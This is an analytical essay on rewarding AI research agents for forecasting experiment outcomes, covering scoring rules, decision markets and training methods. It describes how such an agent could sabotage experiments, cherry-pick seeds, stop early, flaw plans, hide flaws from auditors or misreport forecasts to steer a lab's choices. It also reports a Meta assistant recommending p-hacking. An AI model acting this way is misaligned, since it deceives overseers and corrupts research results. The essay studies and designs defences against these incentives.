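An agent can also push a result in either direction by subtler means, such as choosing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. Suppose removing duplicates really adds 0.5 points, and chance gives the measured gain a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A single run then has a 16% chance of showing a gain of at least 1 point. If the agent makes five runs with different seeds and reports the best, the chance rises to 58%. If the true gain is 1.5 points, reporting the worst of five runs raises the chance of missing the threshold from 16% to 58%.

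The agent can also choose when to stop collecting data. If it tests for significance after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, it will find an effect about 14% of the time when none exists, instead of 5%. An agent that has forecast a null result can stop before it has enough data to detect an effect. The choice of analysis gives it even more freedom, as the simulated employment trials showed.

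### Paying for success

A lab could try to make success worth more than an arranged failure by adding a bonus b when the registered event occurs. An agent that can guarantee failure seals a forecast of 0 and gets a reward of 1. If it works carefully and the event has probability q, it expects

1 − q(1 − q) + bq = 1 + q(q + b − 1).

This is more than 1 only if q is greater than 1 − b, so the agent prefers to arrange a failure whenever the chance of success is below 1 − b.

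| Bonus b | Agent prefers to arrange failure if q is | What it gains by doing so when q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | below 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | below 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | never | −0.09 |

With a bonus smaller than 1, the agent would sabotage the experiments least likely to succeed, including the long shots that a lab most wants tested properly.

Only a bonus of at least 1 removes the motive for every q, but a bonus that large restores the preference for positive results that the scheme was meant to avoid. It can even make faking a success more rewarding than it would be under a simple reward of 1 for positive results and 0 otherwise. With b = 1, an agent that can fake a success seals a forecast of 1 and gets a reward of 2, while careful work earns 1 + q² on average, so the agent gains 1 − q² by faking. Under the simple reward, it would gain only 1 − q. For an experiment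 with a 0.3 chance of success (q = 0.3), the gain from faking is 0.91 with the bonus scheme and 0.70 with the simple reward.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses what amounts to the b = 1 reward to train language models that answer questions and state their confidence. The paper considers the same worry, that a model might give an answer certain to be wrong and report zero confidence in it, and proves that this does not maximize the expected reward. In the paper's version of the reward, which leaves out the constant 1, a calibrated model's expected reward is q² for an answer with probability q of being right, so the most likely answer earns the most. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model trained this way got 62.1% right, compared with 63.0% for one trained on correctness alone, so there was little sign of deliberate failure.

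The bonus suits question answering because a developer always wants the right answer, whereas a lab wants an experiment to succeed only if the hypothesis is true.

Under the log score, no finite bonus is enough. Careful work earns

q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q) + bq

on average, and a guaranteed failure earns 0. As q falls, the expected penalty for uncertainty shrinks more slowly than bq does, so the penalty is larger than the bonus once q is small enough. With a bonus of 5, the agent still prefers to arrange a failure if the chance of success is below about 1.8%. Damani and colleagues likewise note that the log score would not reward correctness, whereas any bounded proper rule can if correctness has enough weight.

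The log score's flaw may matter less in practice than this suggests. An agent can gain at most ln(1 + e^(−b)) by arranging a failure, where b is the bonus for success. That is 0.69 without a bonus but less than 0.007 with a bonus of 5. The main drawback of such a large bonus is that it gives the agent a motive to fake success.

### Rules for forecasters who can act

Shi and colleagues studied forecasters who can influence the outcome after they report. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it never gives forecasters a reason to act against the interests of the principal, who commissions the forecasts, and they characterise all the proper scoring rules with this property. For a yes-or-no event that the principal wants to happen, the forecaster's stake, meaning its reward if the event happens minus its reward if it doesn't, must not be negative at any forecast. Under the Brier loss,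 adding a bonus of 1 when the event happens is enough to ensure this. No bonus is enough under the log score, because the stake there has no lower limit.

They also found that, with n agents, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay on the order of n times as much as one without the property. This is probably because everyone who could do harm needs their own share in success, whereas in an ordinary market one trader's loss can fund another's gain. The larger payments would be a problem for a company that pays employees in money, but they matter much less to a developer training AI agents, because a training reward is only a number.

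Bacon and colleagues require more of their rule, because a manager makes the forecast and a worker does the task. The worker should share information with the manager, the manager should report the expected completion time honestly, and the worker should finish as fast as possible. The two should also gain nothing by colluding. Bacon and colleagues prove that all four conditions hold exactly when each person's score has the form

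score = f(t) + G(m) + (t − m)G′(m),

where m is the forecast time, t is the actual time, G is a convex curve, and f falls steeply enough that finishing later never raises the worker's score or the pair's total. The part with G is the tangent construction behind every proper rule, and f does the work of the bonus for success.

The worker's score has to depend on the forecast's accuracy too. If the score were just twice the forecast time minus the actual time, the worker would hurry, but it would also want the manager to forecast a late finish, so it might hide good news.

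This problem came from a real scheme at IBM. Since 2009 the company had scored software teams on the effort managers predicted and the time tasks took, recorded on "Blue Sheets". The scoring met none of the four conditions. Bacon and colleagues report some evidence of collusion between workers and managers, although much of the data was self-reported.

They did not find a satisfactory way to let a team revise its forecast as work proceeds, which a lab might want during a long training run. If the score is an average over the forecasts, the team can submit many of them just before the work ends, when it knows the answer. If the lab asks for forecasts at fixed intervals, the team may slow down to fit in another forecast.

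A more basic problem for a lab is that both designs assume the principal knows in advance which outcome is better, such as a successful launch or an earlier finish. A lab that wants to know whether duplicates matter needs an agent that won't push the result either way. The agent would have to have no stake in the result, whatever it forecast, and no strictly proper scoring rule allows that.

### When traders can move the outcome

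Companies that run internal prediction markets face the same problem, because the traders are often the people doing the work. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013), a study of markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, lists traders with ulterior motives among the difficulties.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model a market on whether a project will finish on time. Optimistic traders bet on success and then help the project along, while pessimistic traders bet on failure and hold it back. Much of this effort is wasted because the two sides partly offset each other, but they don't usually cancel out exactly.

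This is because a push of a given strength moves a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. If the optimist gives success a 0.4 chance and the pessimist gives it 0.1, the same small push moves the optimist's estimate (0.4 × 0.6)/(0.1 × 0.9), or about 2.7, times as far as the pessimist's. The optimist therefore has more to gain from pushing. With two equally cautious traders, the net push is towards success when the market price is below 0.5 and towards failure when it is above. A lone agent with a Brier reward instead pushes the probability towards an extreme. Ottaviani and Sørensen left it to later work to measure how much manipulation happens.

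Traders can also end up on the same side. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das analyse a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, who later cast votes of 0 or 1. The average vote determines what the market pays, and each trader has private information about the right vote. Once Alice has moved the price down, a vote of 0 always pays her more than a vote of 1, whatever her private information.

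If Bob is likely to trade as well, he and Alice collude without communicating. In a market that uses the quadratic rule and opens at 0.5, Alice moves the price to 0.25, Bob moves it to 0, and both vote 0. They share the largest possible profit, with three quarters going to Alice, and Bob's private information has no effect on the result. They can do the same in the other direction. Alice's price reflects an honest expectation only if Bob probably won't trade and will vote honestly when he doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, this requires Bob to stay out of the market more than 95% of the time. A forecaster and an executor that are copies of one model, and that both earn the forecast reward, would be in much the same position as Alice and Bob when Bob always trades.

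*Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that people seldom manipulate outcomes. The 9/11 Commission looked for trades by people who knew of the attacks in advance and found none. The closest cases to successful sabotage of a firm were ransomware and data-theft attacks that the attackers launched or threatened after selling the firm's stock. The post concludes that sabotage seems limited to people who can trade with their own assets, do the harm personally and feel fairly safe from detection. A research agent that runs its own experiments would meet all three conditions, because it earns the reward, writes the code and can sabotage an experiment in ways that look like ordinary mistakes.

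Manipulation can be common when people can cheaply influence the outcome they are betting on. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* examines a contract on the betting site Polymarket that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over a five-minute period. In some periods, an unusually large burst of Bitcoin trading came in the last ten seconds. When the burst went against a side that the market had given a 90 to 100% chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. The study classes 821 accounts as manipulators based on their profits, not on direct evidence of intent. These accounts made $8.2 million in about two months.

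In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price. The average soon covered the final 60 seconds, so pushing the price in the last ten seconds had only a sixth as much effect. The signs of manipulation largely disappeared. Accounts that had made $7.4 million from manipulated periods in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in an equally long period after it.

A lab can base the registered event on the average of six runs with fixed seeds, so that tampering with one run moves the result only a sixth as much. This protects against an agent that picks a lucky run, but an agent that writes the code can still spoil all six runs with one bug.

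### Whether AI agents already do this

No published study seems to have found an AI agent steering an experiment towards its own forecast. This is weak reassurance, because agents have had little reason to do so.

The nearest evidence is about agents that steer results towards what their users want. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta staff with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly assigned users. In some sessions the agent recommended forms of p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result), such as removing data from unfavourable days. Some users invited this. One asked whether any seven-day period had a significant result. Another said the result would be significant without a certain date and asked for valid reasons to remove it.

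Daley and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please the user. So agents will use these levers when a person wants a particular result, but it is unknown how strongly a forecast reward would push them to do so. Daley and colleagues also point out that analysts' time used to limit such searches, whereas an agent can try another metric or time window in seconds.

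A lab could test for steering directly by giving executors identical plans, telling half of them that they will be scored as if they had given the event a probability of 0.2, and telling the other half that they will be scored as if they had given it 0.8. If the executors don't steer, the event should occur equally often in both groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50%, the lab would need about 385 experiments in each group. At Kanke's cost per experiment, the whole test would cost about $2,300 to $3,900.

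### What the defences leave open

If a separate executor runs the experiment without seeing the forecast or getting any reward from it, the forecasting agent can't leave a bug in the code or pick the best of five runs. But if the agent also wrote the plan, it can still use the plan to steer the result. The plan might tell the executor to remove only exact copies of documents, which leaves nearly all of the duplicates in place, or to train a model too small to benefit. The executor follows the plan faithfully and finds no gain. If the flaw cuts the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.05, the agent gets the same 0.95 as it would by sabotaging the code.

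Scoring the agent against a baseline forecaster that reads the plan helps with obvious flaws, because the agent's expected gain is zero if both forecast 0.05. If the baseline misses the flaw and forecasts 0.5, the agent expects to gain (0.05 − 0.5)² = 0.2025, while an honest plan on which both forecast 0.5 would have gained it nothing. The agent therefore has a reason to hide the plan's flaws. It is safer for another party to review the plan and fill in settings such as model size before the agent forecasts.

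A fixed analysis plan deals with choices that could otherwise be made after seeing the data. It can specify the seeds, the number of runs, when to stop, which data to exclude and which test decides whether the predicted event occurred. Vaccaro offers a preregistration template for experiments whose subjects are AI agents. These experiments have no standard protocol, and many of the choices are in how the researcher words the prompts.

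Meta's experience suggests why the plan has to be this specific. Its agent chooses which procedures to run, and fixed code calculates every number in its reports. This prevents invented results, but the agent could still recommend p-hacking, because it chose what to calculate. Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, and for exclusions made or experiments extended after someone has seen the results. Daley and colleagues let the agent look anywhere when it is debugging, but want product launch decisions to rest on metrics, success criteria and a duration that the experimenters set beforehand.

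Even with a detailed plan, someone has to judge which runs were faulty and should be repeated. An agent could declare a run faulty whenever the result contradicts its forecast, so the plan should define a fault by signs that don't depend on the result, such as an error message or a missing file. The plan also can't guarantee that the code works as intended.

To deter deliberate failure, the lab needs to check the work. Suppose an auditor who reads the code detects deliberate carelessness with probability d, and the agent then gets no reward. Guaranteeing failure earns the agent 1 − d on average, while careful work earns 1 − q(1 − q), so sabotage earns the agent less once d exceeds q(1 − q). This threshold is never more than 25%, which sounds achievable, but the auditor must also tell sabotage from honest error. If the auditor wrongly flags a tenth of careful experiments, the required detection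 rate at q = 0.5 rises to 32.5%. Kanke's auditors found unsound experiments even though the executors had nothing to gain from them, so false alarms could be frequent.

An independent rerun lets the lab check a result without judging the agent's intent. A new implementation, written from the plan by a different agent, can expose bugs that a rerun of the same code, like Kanke's, would repeat. The new implementation reveals an arranged failure only when careful work would have succeeded, which happens with probability q. If the lab reimplements a randomly chosen share r of the experiments and withholds the reward when the two results disagree, an arranged failure earns 1 − rq on average. For an arranged failure to earn less than careful work, r must exceed 1 − q. The lab would have to reimplement more than half of the experiments with a 0.5 chance of success, and more than 80% of those with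 a 0.2 chance.

These figures also hold only if careful implementations always agree. The two models that implemented the same ideas for Bansal and colleagues usually agreed, but not always, so a lab would sometimes penalize honest agents. At these rates of checking, the lab would save little by letting the forecaster run its own experiments. If an independent executor ran every experiment instead, the lab would spend about as much as it takes to run each one once, and would mainly need to check the plan.

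## Forecasts that are read before the experiment is run

An independent executor that never sees the forecast can't steer the result towards it. But a lab has good reasons to read forecasts before committing computing time. Once the lab acts on a forecast, the forecast can change the result without any tampering by the agent, an effect known as *performative prediction*.

### When the report changes the odds

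Suppose a lab puts more effort behind experiments that its agent expects to succeed. If the agent reports a success probability of p, the true probability becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.4p.

A report of 0.5 is wrong, because the lab's response to it makes the true probability 0.4. The only self-consistent report is 1/3, which has an expected Brier loss of 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.222. If the agent reports 0 instead, the lab neglects the experiment and the probability of success falls to 0.2. The expected loss is then (0 − 0.2)² + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2, which is lower. For any report p, the expected loss is

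(p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.2p²,

so 0 is the best report the agent can make. The strictly proper rule now rewards a forecast that the agent knows to be false. It also costs the lab a result, since the experiment would have had a one in three chance after an honest forecast and has only one in five after the false one.

The agent lies because of its stake in the outcome. Close to the honest report, a small misstatement costs almost nothing, because the penalty is the square of the error. But the misstatement also moves the probability of success, and an agent that reports 1/3 has a stake of −0.33, so it gains when success becomes less likely. Let b be the rate at which the report moves the probability, here 0.4. For b below 0.5, the two effects balance where

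p − q = b(p − 0.5).

Under the Brier loss, an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore the agent's best report only if it is 0.5, where the agent's loss is the same for either outcome.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that dishonesty is normally optimal under any smooth, strictly proper rule. If the way reports influence outcomes is drawn at random from a wide range of smooth possibilities, the probability that an honest report short of certainty is optimal is zero. They also show that with the Brier loss and a yes-or-no event, the error can't exceed b/2, where b is the rate at which the report moves the probability. The error of 0.2 in the example above is therefore the largest possible for an influence of that strength, and a rate of only 0.1 would limit the error to 0.05. The log score gives a smaller error in the example, since the agent's best report is about 0.18 and the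 true probability is then 0.27.

The errors are similar in size when there are more outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts over five outcomes under 948 random patterns of influence. The straight-line distance between the best report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of the cases.

For yes-or-no events, a lab that knows an upper limit on b can make the error as small as it likes by changing the scoring rule. In general, the error is b times the stake, divided by the rate at which the stake rises with the report. If the rule makes the stake e^(kp), the error is b/k. To keep the error to 0.02 when b is 0.4, the lab needs k = 20. But a misreport of a given size then lowers the agent's expected score about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as much near 0.75 as near 0.25, so an agent would learn very little about forecasting unlikely events. Oesterheld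 and colleagues prove that every rule that guarantees a limit on the error has an imbalance of this kind, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

Several honest forecasts may also be available, and they can lead to different outcomes. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate if published. The expected Brier loss is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9, so the score gives the AI no reason to choose 0.1 over 0.9, even though publishing 0.1 makes a run much less likely.

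How far a trained agent would exploit its influence depends on the training method. Suppose a developer repeatedly refits the agent to the success rate that followed its last forecast. If its first forecast is 0.5, the next ones are 0.4, 0.36 and 0.344, and they settle at the honest forecast of 1/3. Each update treats past outcomes as fixed, so the agent never learns that a lower forecast would have changed them. Reinforcement learning on the realised score instead tries different forecasts and strengthens those that score well, whatever the reason, so it would push the agent's forecasts towards 0.

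### Why forecasting one's own action is different

This doesn't contradict the theorem of Oka and colleagues, under which a strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty optimal for someone who forecasts their own behaviour. In their model, the worker chooses the plan and the announcement separately, so changing the announcement doesn't change what happens.

Suppose the agent could set the success probability anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 through its own work, and nobody read its forecast. It would sabotage the experiment by choosing 0.2, then honestly report 0.2, for an expected loss of 0.16. If the agent can influence the probability only through its report, it has to report 0 to bring the probability down to 0.2, and this inaccuracy adds 0.04 to its expected loss.

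### Forecasts for each possible decision

Sometimes no honest forecast exists. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% turns out too high, and a forecast of 70% or lower turns out too low. The best-scoring forecast is 70%, which leads the hospital to withhold care that would save most of these patients.

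The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one for each decision. The honest answers are 90% without extra care and 20% with it, and neither depends on what the forecaster says. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that this works in general if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and nothing else influences both. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for each of several emissions scenarios. A lab could ask for the probability of success at each level of computing time.

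But the hospital will make only one of the two decisions, so it can score only one of the forecasts. If both forecasts are honest, the hospital gives the extra care and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that patients would do even worse with the extra care, the hospital withholds it and never tests the claim. The hospital then scores only the accurate 90% forecast, which has an expected loss of 0.09.

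A lab that uses forecasts to choose between experiments has the same problem. Suppose removing duplicates has a 0.5 chance of success, a new way of ordering the documents has a 0.25 chance, and the lab runs whichever has the higher forecast. An honest agent gets the duplicates experiment and an expected loss of 0.25. If it claims that removing duplicates has only a 0.2 chance, the lab tests the new ordering, and the agent's expected loss is 0.1875. (These are the probabilities in an example by Othman and Sandholm, who first analysed the problem in 2010.)

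Scoring against a baseline doesn't solve this. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever a market rates as more likely to be profitable. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't improved. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment, and the trader can expect a Brier gain of (2/3 − 1/3)² = 0.11.

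### Giving every experiment a chance

The standard remedy is for the lab to choose partly at random and to weight each score by the inverse of the probability that it would run that experiment. Say it runs the experiment with the higher forecast nine times in ten, and the other one time in ten. It divides the Brier loss by 0.9 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. The agent's expected weighted loss is then

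0.9 × (first loss)/0.9 + 0.1 × (second loss)/0.1 = first loss + second loss.

The agent would expect this result if the lab ran and scored both experiments, so it gains nothing by influencing which one the lab prefers. Honest forecasts for the duplicates and the new ordering have an expected total of 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Claiming a 0.2 chance for the duplicates raises the expected total by 0.3² = 0.09.

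Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant never marks. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked, students will prepare equally for all of them.

Chen and colleagues prove that in a market, honesty can be strictly best only if every option has some chance of being chosen, so some randomness of this kind is unavoidable. If the lab would never run an experiment, two agents that disagree only about that experiment have the same best report, which can't be honest for both. With a single forecaster there are exceptions, but the lab must still randomise after almost every possible forecast.

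The drawback is that the lab sometimes runs an experiment it thinks is worse. It can make this as rare as it likes, but the scores then become very noisy. If the lab runs the less promising experiment one time in a hundred, it has to multiply the forecast's loss on that run by 100. By the earlier formula for detecting misreports, it takes about 44 runs of the duplicates experiment to detect a forecast of 0.2 when the truth is 0.5, which means about 4,400 rounds at one run per hundred.

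Hudson points out that random selection is also hard to accept when an option is dangerous, because the lab has to be willing to carry out whichever option is selected. An occasional poor choice matters little in small computing experiments like Kanke's. But a lab deciding which of two large models to train would probably not choose at random, even with odds that heavily favored one of them.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) has simulated agents learn from such scores, which brings the approach closer to AI training. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the approach to markets in which people trade contracts. The main experiment with human forecasters used this kind of market.

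### A market that chose which studies to replicate

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports a full trial of randomised selection. The researchers identified 41 social-science experiments published in *PNAS* from 2015 to 2018 and run on Amazon's online labour platform, Mechanical Turk. They gave 162 social scientists $50 each to trade on whether the findings would replicate. The traders knew that market prices would determine which studies the researchers repeated.

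The researchers replicated the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and 2 drawn at random from the remaining 17. A correct share in one of those 24 high- or low-priced studies paid one token, worth 50 cents. A correct share in one of the two random studies paid 8.5 tokens, and shares in the other 15 paid nothing. A correct share in a middle-priced study therefore paid 2/17 × 8.5 = 1 token on average, the same as in any other study, so traders had no reason to concentrate on the studies they expected to be replicated.

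| Group | Studies replicated | Average final price | Successful replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest prices | 12 | 0.87 | 10 (83%) |
| Lowest prices | 12 | 0.30 | 4 (33%) |
| Random | 2 | not reported | 0 |

The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.71). This is similar to the correlation in ordinary replication markets, although the researchers had expected a higher one because studies with extreme prices should be the easiest to tell apart. The market's Brier loss was 0.188, compared with 0.202 for an unpaid survey of the same people. That difference could easily be due to chance, so a lab that only wants to rank experiments might as well use an unpaid survey.

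Randomisation took up only 2 of the 26 replications. The trial shows that people can trade sensibly under these rules, but not that the random draws kept them honest, because there was no comparison market without random draws. With 162 traders and only $50 each, any one person had little power to steer the selection and little to gain from doing so. A single research agent whose forecasts decide what a lab runs would have much more power over the selection and much more to gain from steering it.

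The researchers chose studies with extreme prices to get a clear test of the market. They suggest that someone who wants to learn the most from each replication could instead pick studies priced near 50%, where the outcome is least certain.

### Paying for the decision as well as the forecast

A lab that doesn't want to randomise can instead reward the agent for the value of the outcome and add a smaller reward for accuracy, as described in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose a success is worth 1 to the lab and a failure 0, and the agent receives that value plus 0.2 times its forecast reward. If the agent forecasts honestly, the lab tests the removal of duplicates, and the agent's expected reward is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. If it steers the lab to the new ordering, its expected reward is only 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 ≈ 0.41.

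For this to work, the lab must know roughly how much its options differ in expected value, because the weight on accuracy has to be smaller than the gap between any two of them. Otherwise the agent may still prefer the more predictable one. The larger problem is that most of the reward now depends on success, so an agent that can influence or misreport the result again has a motive to do so.

The same paper also proposes removing the advantage of predictable experiments, which comes from the q(1 − q) part of the expected Brier loss. If the lab runs the same experiment n times and the event occurs in a share m of the runs, it can estimate that part and subtract it:

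penalty = (m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

If the runs are independent, the expected penalty is exactly (p − q)² for any n of at least 2. In the opening example this is (0.6p − 0.2)², which is zero only at the honest report of 1/3, so the agent gains nothing by making success less likely.

Repeated runs of one experiment are rarely independent in the sense required, though. An agent is often uncertain about a fixed fact, such as whether duplicates matter. All six runs may succeed if they do and fail if they don't. Then m is 1 or 0, the correction is zero, and the penalty is the ordinary Brier loss again. The method removes the part of the loss due to random seeds but leaves the part due to not knowing the answer, which is probably larger for a research agent.

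### Keeping the forecast out of sight

The lab can avoid most of these difficulties by hiding the forecast from everyone until the run is over. This has almost no downside if the forecast is used only to train or reward the agent. The agent might still hint at its forecast by how enthusiastically it writes its plan, so whoever allocates the computing time should get the plan in a standard form.

If a lab seals the scored agent's forecasts, it can't use them to decide which experiments to run. Fresh copies of Kanke's models forecast about as well as the proposers did, so an unscored copy could advise on that decision instead. The copy would have no reward for steering the choice, but it would have none for honesty either, so the lab would be relying on habits learned from sealed forecasts to carry over to forecasts that people act on. Hudson lists this kind of carry-over among the ways a model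 could come to exploit its influence.

The *counterfactual oracle*, a design associated with Armstrong, is a compromise in which the lab reads most forecasts but scores only the unread ones. Before each experiment, the lab chooses at random whether to hide the forecast, say with a one in ten chance. If the forecast is hidden, the lab runs the experiment with a standard amount of effort and scores the agent on the result. Otherwise, the lab reads the forecast and acts on it, but the agent's reward doesn't depend on the result. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the general idea as having the forecaster predict a world that it cannot influence.

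If standard effort gives an experiment a 0.35 chance of success, the agent's best report is 0.35. Readers have to remember that this is the probability of success if nobody had read the forecast. That can be exactly what they need. In Hudson's example, if the hospital's standard treatment includes no extra care, the oracle would report a 90% risk of death for the patients, and the hospital would know to help them.

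Nine tenths of the experiments produce no score, so the agent learns more slowly. If the lab uses the forecasts to choose between experiments, it also needs another way to choose when the forecasts are hidden. To keep the agent honest about all the candidates, that method has to give each of them some chance of being chosen, which brings back the drawbacks of random selection.

### Setting two forecasters against each other

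Hudson's own solution lets the lab always run the experiment it likes best. At least two agents forecast every option, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others, so the rewards add up to zero. The lab considers only the most favourable forecast for each option, then picks the option that looks best.

Suppose both agents falsely give the duplicates a 0.2 chance, so the lab tests the new ordering instead. Both forecast it correctly and earn nothing, because an easy experiment helps them equally. Either agent could do better by reporting the true 0.5 for the duplicates. The lab would then run that experiment, and the honest agent could expect to beat the other by 0.3² = 0.09. Overstating a poor option also fails, because the other agent can forecast it honestly and win when the lab runs it.

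Hudson proves that honest forecasting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the lab picks its best option and has an honest forecast for it. Forecasts for the rejected options may be somewhat wrong, because agents have only a weak incentive to get them right. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all agents and outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this, so a developer is unlikely to choose one by accident.

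Zero-sum scoring also fixes the problem in the opening example. Suppose the lab acts on the average of two agents' forecasts, and the probability of success is 0.2 plus 0.4 times that average. If one agent reports 1/3 and the other reports 1/3 + d, the true probability moves from 1/3 to 1/3 + 0.2d. The first agent is then off by 0.2d and the second by 0.8d, so the second loses 0.64d² − 0.04d² = 0.6d² to the first on average. Each agent's best report is 1/3, whatever the other reports.

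Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial environment with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A simulated user chose among the actions based on a model's forecasts, and the training let the model learn from its effect on that choice. With ordinary scoring, the model became more accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an initial rise, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both measures of accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

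In a second test, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model removed this manipulation faster and more completely than ordinary training in which forecasts no longer affected the choice. The result is encouraging, but nobody seems to have tried the method on forecasts of real experiments.

The theorem assumes that all the agents know the same true probabilities. Suppose both know that the duplicates experiment has a 0.5 chance. The new ordering has a 0.4 chance, but only the first agent knows this, and the second puts it at 0.1. If the first agent is honest, the lab runs the duplicates experiment and the agent earns nothing. If it exaggerates and claims 0.51 for the new ordering, the lab instead runs that experiment, which it knows more about, and the agent can expect to gain 0.3² − 0.11²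 = 0.078. Using two copies of one model narrows such gaps in knowledge, but copies that have read different papers or run different pilots will still disagree.

Zero-sum scoring also addresses only influence through the forecasts. An agent that can affect the experiment directly still has a stake in the outcome whenever it disagrees with its rival, just as it does when it disagrees with a baseline forecaster. If it seals a forecast of 0.7 and its rival seals 0.3, its stake is 0.80, twice what it would be without a rival.

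## Training models on forecast scores

A scoring rule determines which forecast scores best, but an AI agent learns what to forecast through training, not from the formula. Its developer collects forecasts, scores them and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. What the agent learns therefore depends on both the rule and the training procedure.

### From a score to a training signal

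In a common method, the model forecasts the same event several times, with some randomness in each attempt. When the experiment finishes, the developer scores the forecasts and subtracts the average score from each. Training then makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely.

Suppose the event has a 0.7 chance of happening and four attempts give the forecasts below. The reward is 1 minus the Brier loss, and each entry is the attempt's reward minus the group average.

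| Forecast | If the event occurs | If it does not | Average over many such experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.135 | +0.265 | −0.015 |
| 0.6 | −0.045 | +0.155 | +0.015 |
| 0.8 | +0.075 | −0.125 | +0.015 |
| 0.9 | +0.105 | −0.295 | −0.015 |

After a success, training strengthens the 0.9 forecast most, and after a failure it strengthens the 0.5 forecast most. Both updates are wrong, because training should favour the two forecasts closest to 0.7, and it does so only on average over many similar experiments. If all four attempts had given the same forecast, the model would have learned nothing from the experiment.

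The standard version of this method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which undermines the incentive for honesty. In the example, the scores are more than twice as spread out after a failure as after a success, so the division gives failures less weight relative to successes. The averages in the last column become −0.63, −0.12, +0.38 and +0.37, and training pushes the forecasts above 0.7. When the forecasts in a group are close together, the rescaled reward is nearly the linear score, under which an agent that believes 0.7 does best by reporting 1. Damani and colleagues left out the division and suggested that this might help on questions where the model is badly miscalibrated.

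### Forecasting published biology experiments

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast the results of real experiments. Their dataset, EDB-Bio, has 96,000 training hypotheses, split equally among three fields. The hypotheses concern whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line, whether cancer cells depend on a particular gene, and whether a genetic variant influences a human trait.

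Each hypothesis comes with up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant. The model states the probability that another experiment whose result it can't see supported the hypothesis. Half the hypotheses were supported. Other people had already run all the experiments, so the model could not affect the outcomes.

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Ibis0 from an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two were trained with a reward of 1 minus the Brier loss, without GRPO's division. One gave a probability immediately, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The third was a classifier, which outputs a number instead of text, and was trained with the log score. They tested all three on 6,000 further hypotheses, alongside two leading models from mid-2026.

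| Forecaster | Brier loss | Chance of ranking a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 untrained, immediate answer | 0.334 | 66% | 0.310 |
| Qwen3 untrained, reasoning first | 0.297 | 70% | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.288 | 74% | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | 0.239 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | 50% | 0 |
| Ibis0, reasoning first | 0.207 | 73% | 0.033 |
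| Ibis0, immediate answer | 0.193 | 77% | 0.032 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 0.066 |

The two leading models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, but their probabilities were too low, and their losses were higher than those of a constant 0.5 forecast. One likely reason is that real effects are rare in the source data (about 9% of the drug measurements are significant), while Igoe and colleagues selected hypotheses so that half were supported. Instructing the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration modestly but made their rankings worse.

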